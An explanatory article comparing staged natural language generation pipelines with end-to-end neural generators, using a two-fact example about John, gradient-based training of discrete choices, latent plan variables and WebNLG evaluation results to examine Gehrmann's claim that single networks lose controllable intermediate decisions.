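# End-to-end neural text generation and the loss of controllable intermediate decisions

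## Text generators built in stages and text generators learned as one network

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that studies and builds programs that write text in a human language such as English. The input may be a table of weather measurements, a patient's record, a few facts from a database or a long document that needs a summary. According to Reiter's *Natural Language Generation* (2024), commercial use goes back to 1992, when the company CoGenTex put FoG, a program that writes weather forecasts, into operation. Until the mid-2010s, most such programs worked in stages, with one part deciding what to say and later parts deciding how to say it. Around 2015, researchers began to replace the stages with a single neural network that learns from examples how to turn input into text, and today's chatbots descend from those networks.

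The change improved the prose but may also have reduced people's control over it. In a staged program, a person can inspect the intermediate steps, see that the program will mention someone's employer before their birthplace, and swap the two. Gehrmann (2020) argued in his Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, that networks trained on the whole task take this possibility away. Whether he was right depends on what each kind of system does between input and text. A very small input is enough to show how the two differ.

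### Two facts through a pipeline

In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) start from two facts, each written as a subject, a relation and an object: (John, birthPlace, London) and (John, employer, IBM). They count twelve ways to structure a text that states both facts, before any choice of words. Four use one sentence, which can start from John and give either fact first, start from London, or start from IBM ("IBM employs John, who was born in London"). The other eight use two sentences, with the facts in either order and each sentence starting from either the subject or the object of its fact.

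A pipeline is a generator made of separate modules that run in sequence, each passing a readable result to the next. In *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, Reiter (1994) surveyed the systems then in practical use and found that they had largely settled on the same arrangement. In *Building applied natural language generation systems*, Reiter and Dale (1997) divided the work into six tasks. The John example goes through these tasks as follows, in simplified notation.

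| Stage | Result a person can read | One change a person could make |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | birthPlace: London; employer: IBM | Strike out the birthplace, which leaves "John works for IBM." |
| Ordering | 1. employer; 2. birthPlace | Swap the two lines |
| Grouping into sentences | [employer] [birthPlace] | Merge the brackets: "John works for IBM and was born in London." |
| Word choice | PERSON work for COMPANY. PERSON be born in CITY. | Replace "work for" with "be employed by" |
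| Referring expressions | John work for IBM. He be born in London. | Put "John" back in place of "He" |
| Surface realisation | John works for IBM. He was born in London. | Join the sentences with a semicolon |

The first two stages are content planning, which means deciding what to say and in what order. The first three stages produce a plan, which explicitly records the content, its order and its division into sentences. Surface realisation, the last stage, turns the finished plan into grammatical sentences. Every row includes at least one intermediate decision, which is a choice made between the input and the final wording.

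People did make such changes in working systems. Babytalk, a family of programs from the University of Aberdeen, wrote reports on babies in intensive care. The first version of its planner kept only the events with the highest importance scores, and a sudden change scored higher than a slow one. So a report could state that a baby's blood oxygen reading had suddenly decreased to 8.1 and, a sentence later, that it had suddenly decreased to 9.3. The reading had risen slowly in between, but the planner had left out the rise as clinically unimportant. Readers complained. Reiter's remedy is to change content selection so that it keeps the slow rise, which lets the second sentence open with "After increasing to 19".

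In his other example, the module learned its word choices from data. SumTime, a forecast generator, took its time phrases from a collection of forecasts by five human forecasters. When the developers inspected the learned model, they found that forecasters used "by evening" to mean different times. One had used it 30 times for six o'clock and twice for midnight, and another 80 times for midnight and twice for six o'clock. The developers barred the model from using such phrases. A person can therefore still read and correct what a module has learned from examples, provided the module's job is narrow and its result is readable.

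### The same two facts through a network

When the field moved to generators learned as one network, the common design was the encoder-decoder. One network, the encoder, turns the input into numbers, and a second, the decoder, turns those numbers into words. Gehrmann describes the general steps, which apply to John as follows.

A programmer first flattens the facts into a row of words, such as "John birthPlace London John employer IBM". Each word then becomes a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The encoder goes along the row and replaces each vector with a new one that also reflects the surrounding words, so the vector for the first "John" can include some information about his birthplace and the vector for the second some information about his employer.

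The decoder writes one word at a time. At step *t* it holds a vector *h*ₜ that sums up the text so far. Attention, the part that links the two networks, compares *h*ₜ with the encoder's vector for each input word, *x*ₛ, and computes a score. In one popular version the score is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A further calculation rescales the scores into weights *a*ₜ,ₛ that add up to 1, and the network takes the weighted sum of the input vectors:

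*c*ₜ = Σₛ *a*ₜ,ₛ *x*ₛ

From *h*ₜ and *c*ₜ together it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far runs "John works for" and the attention weight on "IBM" is 0.9. The sum then consists mostly of the vector for "IBM", and "IBM" will probably come out as the likeliest next word. The program adds a word to the text and runs the whole calculation again. The probability of a complete text *y*, given the input *x*, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

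*p*(*y* | *x*) = Πₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Developers train the system on inputs paired with texts that people wrote for them. Training adjusts the word vectors, encoder, attention and decoder together to make the human-written text more probable. This is end-to-end training, in which the only error signal comes from the final output. The resulting single-network generator produces no readable intermediate result between input and text.

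This network put the employer first when it generated "works" after "John", perhaps with a probability of 0.5 against 0.3 for "was". That word fixed both the order of the facts and the choice of verb. A full stop after "IBM" fixed the sentence division. The only record of these choices is the text itself. Attention is the easiest part of the network to read, and Gehrmann built a debugging tool for machine translation partly around it. But an attention weight concerns only the next word, so it gives a person little idea of the order in which the facts will come.

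Today's large language models also write step by step from computed probabilities. Nearly all use the transformer, a 2017 design that replaces the encoder's word-by-word reading with attention among the words. Developers first pretrain the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of general text. Early models of this kind were sensitive to phrasing. Reiter shows that one, BLOOM, correctly supplied "rouge" when the prompt looked like an entry in a word list, but answered an ordinary request with a paragraph on why "red" has no unique translation. Developers removed much of this sensitivity through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, and through training on people's judgements of the model's answers. Instead of collecting thousands of examples about people and their employers, a user can now paste in the two facts and ask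 for two sentences, birthplace first. Prompts give users a new way to state preferences about order or content, although Reiter warned in 2024 that control by prompt "does not always work".

### Why the field moved, and what it gave up

The main attraction of end-to-end networks was their fluency. Someone writing rules to produce varied text has to specify when "scored in the 4th minute" is better than "scored after four minutes", and Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, note that it is hard to make such rules properly sensitive to context. A network learns these choices from its training examples.

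Researchers measure output quality mainly with BLEU and human ratings. BLEU is an automatic score that counts how many short word sequences an output shares with texts people wrote for the same input, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. For human ratings, people grade the outputs on qualities such as fluency or accuracy. BLEU is easy to compute, but it can mislead. If the human text is "John works for IBM. John was born in London.", an output that wrongly replaces "London" with "Paris" scores very well, while the correct sentence "London is the birthplace of John, who works for IBM" scores badly.

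The second attraction of end-to-end training was that it saved labour. Reiter, who has built rule-based systems for more than thirty years, calls writing the rules for a large one a daunting task. End-to-end training replaces that task with data collection, which also takes work. The E2E challenge, a shared test in which systems write restaurant descriptions of about ten words from eight features, needed roughly 50,000 pairs of features and text. But ordinary people can write these descriptions, and nobody has to label the stages in between, as they would to train the separate modules of a pipeline. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, could train their modules only because an earlier project had added the correct order, sentence division, wording template and references to an existing collection of texts. Moryossef and colleagues had no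 plans in their training data, so they inferred them by matching the sequence of names in each human text to the possible plans.

Modules also pass on their errors, so if the ordering module makes a poor choice, every later module works from it. Gatt and Krahmer describe a related problem, the "generation gap". An early module can choose an order that turns out to be ambiguous once the sentences exist, or select more content than a length limit allows because there are no words to count yet. They also report an experiment by Zarrieß and Kuhn with two modules, one for syntax and one for referring expressions, in which whichever module ran second did worse. A single network has no such handovers, but it conditions each word on the words before it, so an early error can still make the later text worse.

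These are good reasons, but they don't show that one network writes better than a pipeline. Castro Ferreira and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that end-to-end systems had become possible but that nobody had systematically checked whether they were better. The choice between stages and a single network is also separate from the choice between rules and learning, since every module in a pipeline can be a neural network. Early enthusiasts often confused the two choices.

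Pipelines offered advantages in return, some of them ordinary engineering ones. A surface realiser that applies English grammar can be used in both a weather system and a hospital system. Developers can test each module alone, and when a report goes wrong they can find the stage that caused it. A program can also check a plan against the input. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) describes a planning stage whose plans provably contain all the input facts and no others. This property is called faithfulness, and neural networks of the period were weak at it. Moryossef and colleagues list omitted, repeated, altered and invented facts among their errors.

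Pipelines are still in use. In the system behind *Evaluation of NMT-Assisted Grammar Transfer for a Multi-Language Configurable Data-to-Text System* (2025), the user chooses the data fields and the sentences, then picks the grammatical details from valid options the program offers. Only the surface realisation is fully automatic. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) presents a program that turns formal mathematics into readable prose through text planning, referring expressions and surface realisation, much as Reiter and Dale described them. In *Questions from readers of my book*, Reiter (2026) sees rules used mostly where a wrong text would do harm, and often in hybrids where rules select the content and a language model words it. He recommends explicit content planning wherever it is feasible, though he thinks it mostly isn't in open-ended conversation.

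### Gehrmann's journalist

Gehrmann illustrates the problem with Anna, a journalist who wants a summary of a long article she has written. A summarisation network gives her a draft built around a passage she considers unimportant. She can discard the draft or rewrite most of it by hand, but she lacks fine-grained control, the ability to change one chosen aspect of a text and leave the rest as it was. In a pipeline, she could replace the passage at the content selection stage. The network has no such stage because, Gehrmann explains, deep learning models "do not take discrete decisions along a reasoning chain". A discrete decision is a choice among separate options, such as the two possible orders for John's facts.

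Gehrmann asks for both interpretability and controllability. Interpretability means that a person can understand how the system reached its output. Controllability means that a person who disagrees with the reasoning can change it and get a different output to match. Anna might have only interpretability if the screen highlights the sentences the network relied on, so that she sees what went wrong, but she can't use the highlights to change the output. A user who forces John's text to begin with "London is" has some control over the order of the facts, but doesn't learn why the network preferred another order. Gehrmann holds that a writer who is answerable for the text needs both, and he went on to build a summariser with a content selection step that the user can see and override.

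He says only that people cannot control these networks *in the ways* they could control the older systems, so other kinds of control may be possible. The summarisers he had in mind in May 2020 took in a document and returned a summary, and users had no way to give them instructions. Anna could now type "lead with the court ruling" into a prompt. That is a real gain for her, but it is a request about the finished text. She still wouldn't know whether the model chooses its content at any identifiable point, whether she could read that choice if it does, or whether the text would change to match if she changed it. In John's pipeline, the order of the facts is a two-line list that she can read and edit. If she swaps the lines, the birthplace comes first, because the later modules have no other order to work from.

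## Why training one network on whole texts leaves no separate decisions to change

A designer could build John's two-line list into a neural network. One part would score the two facts, put the higher-scoring one first and pass that order to the decoder. A person could read the order and reverse it. The early single-network generators had no such part, partly because the standard training method cannot adjust a part that picks one option outright.

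### Hard choices and gradients

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of training examples, a program measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the network to calculate how much the error would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

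Suppose the human-written text puts John's birthplace first, but the scoring part gives the employer 2 and the birthplace 1. A hard choice, or argmax, takes the option with the highest score, which is the employer. If the birthplace's score rises to 1.1, the argmax still picks the employer. The decoder receives the same input and the error doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't raise the score further. The choice switches abruptly where the two scores cross and stays the same everywhere else. Niculae, Corro and colleagues describe the argmax as discontinuous and "flat almost everywhere" in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023).

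Designers therefore replace the choice with a weighted average. The usual tool is softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

employer: *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73  birthplace: *e*¹ / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.27

The decoder now receives 0.73 times the vector for the employer plus 0.27 times the vector for the birthplace. If the birthplace's score rises to 1.1, the weights shift to 0.71 and 0.29. The blend and the error each change a little, so the program has a gradient to follow. Attention works this way, and Niculae and colleagues derive it as a softened version of looking up a single item.

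When a network uses softmax to blend two facts, it no longer chooses which to tell first. Softmax gives every option a weight above zero, so both facts always contribute, and "73% employer" is not an order for telling them. Blending also works only for things that can be averaged. A program can average two vectors, but averaging two computer programs does not produce one that runs, and averaging "employer first" with "birthplace first" does not produce a usable plan.

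There are ways to keep the hard choice, but each has a drawback. The cleanest is to run the decoder once for every option and weight the resulting errors by the options' probabilities, which vary smoothly even though the options don't. John's twelve possible structures would take twelve runs. Ordering ten facts would take 3,628,800 runs, one for each possible order, even before dividing the facts into sentences.

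Sampling takes less computation. The program picks an option at random according to the current probabilities, measures how good the resulting text is and makes options that did well more probable. On average this gives the right gradient, but single estimates vary so much that learning can stall. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) avoided sampling for this reason in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*. They used a softmax with a "temperature", a number that divides the scores, and lowered it during training until the blend was nearly a hard choice. At a temperature of 0.1, John's employer would get a weight of 0.99995. The gradient is then close to zero again, so the designer has to balance a close approximation to a hard choice against a useful training signal.

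A cruder method, the straight-through estimator, makes a hard choice when generating but treats it as smooth during the backward calculation. The resulting gradient is wrong but often good enough. Niculae and colleagues report a comparison on a task where the experimenters knew the right intermediate choices. Smooth blends trained faster and more reliably, while straight-through methods were better at recovering those choices. Both did about equally well on the final task.

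Training networks to make discrete choices can greatly reduce accuracy or require much more computation. Niculae and colleagues also describe a game in which one network picks one of 16 images and sends a second network a single code word from a list of 256. The second network must identify the image from that word. The best sampling method succeeded 55% of the time, while trying all 256 words for every example reached 93%. A method that sets most of the probabilities to exactly zero also reached 93%, with only about three runs per example.

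The obstacle is specific to gradient descent. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network whose output moved in 55 flat steps. Training with a smooth approximation of the steps was slow and sometimes failed, but an update rule that did not use the gradient solved the problem efficiently. Still, developers train nearly all text generators with gradient descent, and a blend is the easiest thing to train that way.

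### Many divisions of labour fit the same texts

Even a network that can make a discrete choice might not use it for the decision its designer intended. The training error depends only on the probability the network gives the human-written words, not on how it computes that probability.

A network can handle the choice between one sentence and two in different ways. One network might choose two sentences with a probability of 0.6 before it writes anything, and then put a full stop after "John works for IBM" whenever it has chosen two. Another might choose nothing in advance and, on reaching "IBM", give the full stop a probability of 0.6 and "and" a probability of 0.4. If the two networks agree on all the other words, they give every text the same probability and have the same error on every example. A person could find the number of sentences in the first network and change it early on, but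 in the second there is nothing to find until the full stop is due. A third network could spread the decision over thousands of numbers that also affect the choice of verb, and the training data would provide no basis for choosing among the three.

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) makes the same point about networks built from modules. The designer intends a role for each module, but the network's structure only suggests that role, and "nothing enforces" that the module learns it.

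Researchers had hoped that a network's structure would be enough to give its parts separate functions. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) describes networks that answer questions about pictures by chaining small modules with names such as *detect[cat]*. The names were "a notational convenience", and *detect[cat]* was supposed to learn to recognise cats as a by-product of end-to-end training rather than being set up to do so.

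Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules learn their intended jobs in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. To decide whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a pair of images, their network runs *find* to locate the dogs, *filter* to keep the black ones, and *count* to compare the two totals. Experts marked what each module should have picked out in 536 examples, and the researchers scored the modules against these marks from 0 to 1. The best possible score was 0.89, because the system could choose only among regions that an earlier program had proposed. The most flexible version answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, about as many as a network without modules, but its modules scored 0.11. In one example, *find* missed a dog because it was already doing part of the filtering, yet the final answer was still right.

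Someone who added the missing dog to the output of *find* in that network could not have predicted the effect on the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of such systems, cites another network, built to mark out regions of an image, in which one module ended up doing preprocessing instead of its intended job. The same argument applies to networks that write prose rather than answer questions, because their training error also does not depend on which part of the network does which job.

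### The price of leaving out the intermediate steps

The obvious solution is to train the network on examples of the intermediate steps as well as the final output. Researchers have studied, in theory and in experiments, how much a network loses without these examples. They ask whether the network can learn the task at all rather than whether a person can edit what it has learned, but labelled steps matter for both.

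Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task from small images that each contain one line, sloping up or down. The network receives *k* images and must determine whether the number of downward lines is odd or even. One part gives each image a score, and a second part combines the scores. When the researchers also supplied the slope of every line, the network learned the task within 2,500 training steps for every *k* they tried. When they supplied only the final answer, it learned the task for one and two images but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 steps.

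Each half of that task is easy by itself. But with three images, whether a better reading of the first line improves the final answer depends on the other two, which the network cannot yet read either. The corrections point in all directions and mostly cancel out. For an idealised version of the task, the researchers proved that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with *k*. Glasmachers found a similar problem when he stacked identical small modules that only had to pass on a number from 1 to 10 unchanged. Training time grew roughly tenfold with each added module, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations.

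Theorists have since measured the gap in numbers of examples. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a generator that produces a chain of *T* symbols, of which only the last counts as the answer. If the training examples show the whole chain, the number of examples needed does not depend on *T* at all. If they show only the answer, the number can grow in proportion to *T*, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the family of generators. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) puts a ceiling on the difference, for a chain of *M* steps and a permitted error rate *ε*:

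*m*(answer only, *ε*) ≤ (40*M*/*ε*) × (1 + *m*(whole chain, *ε*/24))

Here *m* is the number of examples needed. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1, the factor in front is 40,000, so this is a very loose upper bound. It still means that a learner with enough examples can learn without being shown the intermediate steps. But the learner in the proof tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps, which no computer could do for all but short chains. Labels for those steps help most by reducing computing time. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that some tasks are unlearnable end to end but become learnable when the training data include the results of the sub-tasks, provided each sub-task is simple and depends on only a few earlier ones.

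A single network can still learn to write well-organised text. Training scores a text generator on every word, and the words of a well-ordered text contain a good deal of information about its order, so the generator gets much more guidance than a network trained only on the answers "odd" and "even". That is probably why end-to-end training worked so well for prose. The theory does explain how a network can learn local wording easily and still struggle with choices that depend on many earlier ones.

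### Setting a plan and waiting for one

The formula for a single-network generator multiplies the probabilities of single words and contains no term for a plan. A designer who wants one has to add it as a discrete latent variable, an unobserved choice among separate options that the model uses while generating. With *z* for the plan, the probability of a text becomes a sum over all possible plans:

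*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the model gives the plan "employer first" a probability of 0.7 and "birthplace first" a probability of 0.3. It writes "John was born in London. He works for IBM." with a probability of 0.2 under "birthplace first" and never under "employer first". The text's overall probability is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If a person sets *z* to "birthplace first", the model generates from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) alone, with no sum over plans, and the text's probability rises to 0.2 without any searching.

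*Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt et al., 2019) calls such variables "hooks" and compares each one to a lever that sends a train left or right. Without the lever, an observer may be able to predict where the train will end up, but not which track it will take. The model can also work backward from a finished text to calculate which value of the variable *z* probably produced it.

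The formula includes a variable for the plan, *z*, but does not guarantee that the text will follow it. If *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the same for every *z*, the equation still holds, but changing the plan has no effect on the text. Hu and colleagues warn that changing one such variable, say from positive to negative sentiment, can unintentionally alter other features of the sentence, and they added a term to the training error to discourage this. Hooks also make training harder, so Gehrmann and colleagues used only one kind in their system.

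Without *z*, a person can only ask for a property of the finished text, such as "two sentences, with the birthplace in the second". The simplest method is to generate texts and throw away those that lack the property. If the model produces the wanted structure with probability 0.02, this takes 1/0.02 = 50 attempts on average, and more than a third of the time the first 50 attempts all fail. If there are two independent requirements, each met with probability 0.02, a text meets both with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so finding one takes 2,500 attempts on average.

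The alternative is to steer the model while it is writing. For each candidate next word, the program would multiply the word's ordinary probability by the chance that a text continuing from there will have the property. Calculating that chance exactly means summing over all possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten words. The program therefore has to estimate the chance, either by sampling some continuations or by using a second model trained to predict it.

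Prompts can reduce the number of attempts needed because they change *x*. If the instruction "write two sentences, birthplace second" raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.5, two attempts are enough on average, and current language models often follow such simple requests the first time. Someone still has to check the result, and many attempts are still needed for a requirement that the model rarely meets even when asked.

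### Joint training, missing labels and soft connections

People tend to use "end-to-end" to mean three things at once: developers train all the parts together, nobody labels the intermediate steps, and the system makes no discrete choices between receiving the input and producing the text. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

| System | Parts trained together | Labels for intermediate steps | Hard choice in the middle |
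|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of separately trained neural modules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standard encoder-decoder | Yes | No | No |
| Picture network of Subramanian and colleagues, with extra labels | Yes | For *find* and *filter* | No |
| Code-word game | Yes | No | Yes |

The code-word game shows why a discrete choice is not enough for control. A person could intercept code word 12 and send code word 200 instead, but would not know what either meant.

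Joint training seems to do the least harm of the three. Subramanian and colleagues kept it throughout while changing other parts of their system. Replacing the flexible *count* module with one that had no access to the image, and so could not do the other modules' work, raised the modules' score from 0.11 to 0.28. First training *find* and *filter* on labelled examples from another dataset raised it to 0.36 with no further loss of accuracy. Combining this with a change that hid irrelevant words from each module gave 0.47, at 68.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the version that scored 0.11. In their network for questions about written passages, labels for some modules brought the modules' outputs closer to the intended ones and slightly improved the answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe their "decomposition" approach as minimising the errors on both the slopes and the final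 answer, so the labels made the difference there, rather than any separation between the two parts.

Gehrmann blames models that "combine all the NLG planning steps into a single function". This accurately describes the standard encoder-decoder, which has all three properties. But the experiments suggest that developers could keep most of the convenience of joint training and still get parts with recognisable roles if they restricted each part's input and labelled some data, although end-to-end training was meant to avoid the need for labels.

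### Is every word a decision?

An obvious objection to Gehrmann's remark that these models make no discrete decisions is that they make one at every word. Hu and colleagues describe generation as "a sequence of discrete decision making". A person can read each choice and overrule it. These choices don't block training either, because during training the decoder receives the preceding words from the human-written text, so no gradient has to pass through its own choices.

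The objection is partly right, because changing one word is sometimes enough. If a person replaces "works" with "was" after "John", the birthplace will almost certainly come first. But to get two sentences as well, the person has to wait for "London" and intervene again. The problem is worse in a longer text. No single word corresponds to Anna's decision to leave a passage out of her summary, so she would have to recognise and block every sentence that might introduce it. Word choices are too small for decisions like hers, and they come too late for her to see what else depends on them.

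The objection is stronger when the model writes a plan before it writes the text. The plan consists of discrete words that people can read and edit. A language model that first writes "1. birthplace; 2. employer" has produced something very like John's two-line list. But unlike the later modules of a pipeline, the model still has the original facts and the rest of its prompt, and may write the text in another order. Gehrmann's description fits the summarisers of 2020 better than it fits a model that plans first, though only a test can show whether the text follows the plan.

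### Where a person can still step in

A person can intervene at several points in a single-network generator that has no plan, but these points differ in how directly they affect the decision the person wants to change.

| Place | Example with John's facts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Delete the birthplace, or add "birthplace first" to the prompt | The model may ignore the request or change other things as well |
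| Decoding | Force the text to begin "London is", or forbid a full stop after "IBM" | Reaches only decisions that depend on particular words |
| Weights | Train the model further on texts that put the birthplace first | Affects every later text, not just this one |
| Activations | Change the numbers the network computes while it writes | Someone must first find out which numbers matter |
| Output | Generate many texts and keep one that fits, or edit by hand | Rare structures take many attempts, and hand-editing returns the work to the writer |

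Deleting a fact from the input comes closest to the control a pipeline offers, because a network that never receives the birthplace has little basis for including one, though it could still make one up. Changing the order is harder, because the network may have learned from its training texts to begin with the employer even if the person lists the birthplace first in the input.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing a text. They are the only item on the list that could contain a hidden plan. Training neither requires nor prevents such a plan, and researchers have found signs of planned rhyme words in language models' activations before the models write the line.

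## Describing database facts: staged and single-network systems compared

The two facts about John follow the format of WebNLG, a collection of facts and texts that researchers have used since 2017 to compare text generators. Each item pairs one to seven facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, with one or more reference texts that crowd workers wrote to express them. The version that Castro Ferreira and colleagues used in 2019 contains 25,298 texts for 9,674 sets of facts, in 15 domains such as astronauts, airports and food. Five domains, including athletes and politicians, appear only in the test set, so researchers can measure how well a system handles subjects and relations absent from its training data.

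A good WebNLG text states every fact in its input set, so the collection tests ordering, sentence division and wording but not content selection. Basketball reports do test content selection, because a system must choose from hundreds of statistics.

### Five stages against one network

Castro Ferreira and colleagues built each kind of system twice, once with transformers and once with gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads its input one word at a time. The staged system follows the same steps as the pipeline for John's facts, with separate networks for ordering, grouping into sentences, word choice and referring expressions. The word-choice network writes a template with numbered slots for the names, such as "ENTITY-1 play for the club ENTITY-2", and the next network fills the slots. Rules then put the verbs and articles in their proper forms. The single networks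 generate the text directly from the facts.

For comparison, the researchers included two entries from the 2017 WebNLG challenge: Melbourne, a neural network, and UPF-FORGe, a pipeline of handwritten grammar rules. They also built a staged system that makes its choices at random. Crowd workers rated 223 texts from each source on a scale from 1 to 7 for fluency and for how clearly the text expressed the data.

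| System | BLEU, seen domains | BLEU, unseen domains | Fluency rating, unseen | Content rating, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, five stages | 55.75 | 38.55 | 4.91 | 4.67 |
| GRU, single network | 57.20 | 6.25 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| Transformer, five stages | 56.35 | 38.92 | 4.05 | 3.64 |
| Transformer, single network | 50.79 | 5.88 | 4.32 | 3.81 |
| Stages with random choices | 41.72 | 41.51 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
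| Melbourne | 54.52 | 33.27 | 4.65 | 4.15 |
| UPF-FORGe | 40.88 | 35.70 | 5.51 | 5.24 |
| Human-written texts | – | – | 5.63 | 5.63 |

The two GRU systems performed similarly on seen domains. The single network had a slightly higher BLEU score, while the raters gave the staged system slightly higher scores for fluency (5.51 to 5.40) and content (5.48 to 5.21). Only the difference in content was statistically significant.

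The single networks performed poorly on domains absent from their training data. One test item gives four facts about the songwriter Ace Wilder. The single transformer produced "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." Astronauts are one of the training domains, and the network described one instead of Wilder. The staged GRU system wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which is correct but omits the birth year and the fact that Wilder sings solo.

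Two of the researchers then read 75 texts from each system, covering the different domains and sizes of input, without knowing which system had produced them. The staged GRU system stated all the facts in 67% of its texts and added something unsupported in 1%, compared with 47% and 41% for the single GRU network. The staged transformer system stated all the facts in 68% and added something unsupported in 8%, compared with 39% and 53% for the single transformer. Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that explicit intermediate steps lead to better texts.

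### How much of the gap comes from the stages

The staged systems had two advantages besides their stages. They learned from the labelled intermediate steps, which the single networks never received, and they used rules to write out dates, numbers and some names. When a name was missing from the training data, a rule copied it from the database and removed the underscores. The single networks had to generate names such as "Ace Wilder" without these rules.

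Melbourne's results give some idea of how much the names matter. This encoder-decoder replaces each name with a tag such as ENTITY-1 and a type such as PERSON, then writes a text containing the tags, and a simple program puts the names back. It has no stage for ordering or sentence division, so it offers a user no plan to edit. Yet it scored 33.27 on unseen domains, closing more than four-fifths of the gap between the single GRU network and the staged one. That fraction is only a rough guide, because a different team built Melbourne and it has other peculiarities, such as splitting the relation "floorArea" into two ordinary words. ADAPT, another entry in the challenge and a single end-to-end network, scored 60.59 on seen domains, higher than any system in the table, but only 10.53 on unseen ones.

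Researchers disagree about whether the Melbourne system is end-to-end. Castro Ferreira and colleagues say it isn't, because it writes a template first, while Moryossef and colleagues say it is. For Gehrmann's argument, it belongs with the single networks, because nobody can use its template to choose the order of the facts before the network writes them down.

The planning stages can't explain much of the advantage on unseen domains, because they worked badly there. The GRU ordering network matched an order used by a human writer on 56% of the seen inputs but only 10% of the unseen ones. Random shuffling matched one 35% of the time. The network probably did worse than chance because it wrote out the relation names one by one and could drop or replace an unfamiliar one, whereas shuffling keeps them all. The network that divided the facts into sentences was right 13% of the time on unseen domains,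 compared with 30% for random division.

The staged system with random choices is a starker example of the same point. It shuffles the facts, splits them into sentences at random, picks any training template that fits the relations it has seen before, and inserts the names. It had the highest BLEU score on unseen domains. Raters put it well below UPF-FORGe, which is a reason for caution about BLEU, but they still rated it significantly above the single GRU network for both fluency and content. Random ordering was enough to beat that network, as long as a separate step handled the names.

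The clear advantage for staged systems comes only from the GRU models. On unseen domains, raters scored the single transformer higher than the staged one for both fluency and content, though neither difference was significant.

The staged system keeps some advantage after accounting for placeholders. Melbourne stated all the facts in 73% of the 75 texts, compared with 67% for the staged GRU system, but it added unsupported content in 19%, compared with 1%. Raters also gave the staged GRU system a significantly higher content score on unseen domains. So the stages, or the labels that came with them, seem to have helped mainly by preventing additions. The 2019 comparison can't show which of the two was responsible, because it did not include a single network trained on the same labels, for example one that writes out the order and the sentence division before the text.

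Pretraining soon removed the single network's weakness on new subjects. *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) describes further training T5, a pretrained transformer, on WebNLG without stages. The smallest version scored 38.8 BLEU on unseen domains, about the same as the staged transformer, and a larger one reached 52.8. *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) reports 54.69 for a slightly different T5 set-up, and 65.05 on seen domains. The remaining gap of about ten points may reflect relations that the network never saw expressed in a sentence during WebNLG training, such as "party" for a politician's political party. BLEU can mislead, but both results mean that single networks had done poorly on unfamiliar subjects because they were small and trained on one small collection, not because they lacked stages.

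### A plan chosen from every possible plan

Moryossef and colleagues concentrated on seen domains, arguing that anyone building a real system could supply a few example sentences for each relation. They used an ordinary program to plan the text and a neural network only to word it.

The program begins by listing every possible plan. It divides the facts into sentences in every possible way. Then, for each sentence, it starts from each entity (a person, place, date or other item that a fact connects) in turn and follows the facts outward in every order. If it starts from London, it reaches John and then IBM, which gives the plan for "London is the birthplace of John, who works for IBM." Two facts have 12 possible plans, but one set of four facts had 1,295 and one set of five had 9,460.

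To learn which plans people prefer, the program first recovers plans from the human-written texts. It splits a text into sentences, looks for the entities' names in each, and searches its list for a plan with the same sentence division and the same order of names. In "John works for IBM. He was born in London." it cannot match "He" to any name, but it still accepts a plan that has John in that place because John has already appeared. The program found a matching plan for 76% of the training texts, and the researchers trained only on those.

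From the recovered plans the program estimates four kinds of probability and multiplies them to score each candidate plan:

score = *P*(direction of each relation) × *P*(number of reversed relations) × *P*(sentence sizes) × *P*(sequence of relations)

Direction is the choice between phrasings such as "is managed by" and "is the manager of". In the WebNLG texts, people expressed the relation "manager" in the first way 68% of the time. The second factor reflects how longer texts usually reverse one or two relations. The third depends on how often people split a given number of facts in a particular way, such as seven facts into groups of three, two and two. The last is higher for relations that tend to appear together, such as birthplace and birth date. All these probabilities come from counting, so a developer who disagrees with the winning plan can look up which factor put it ahead.

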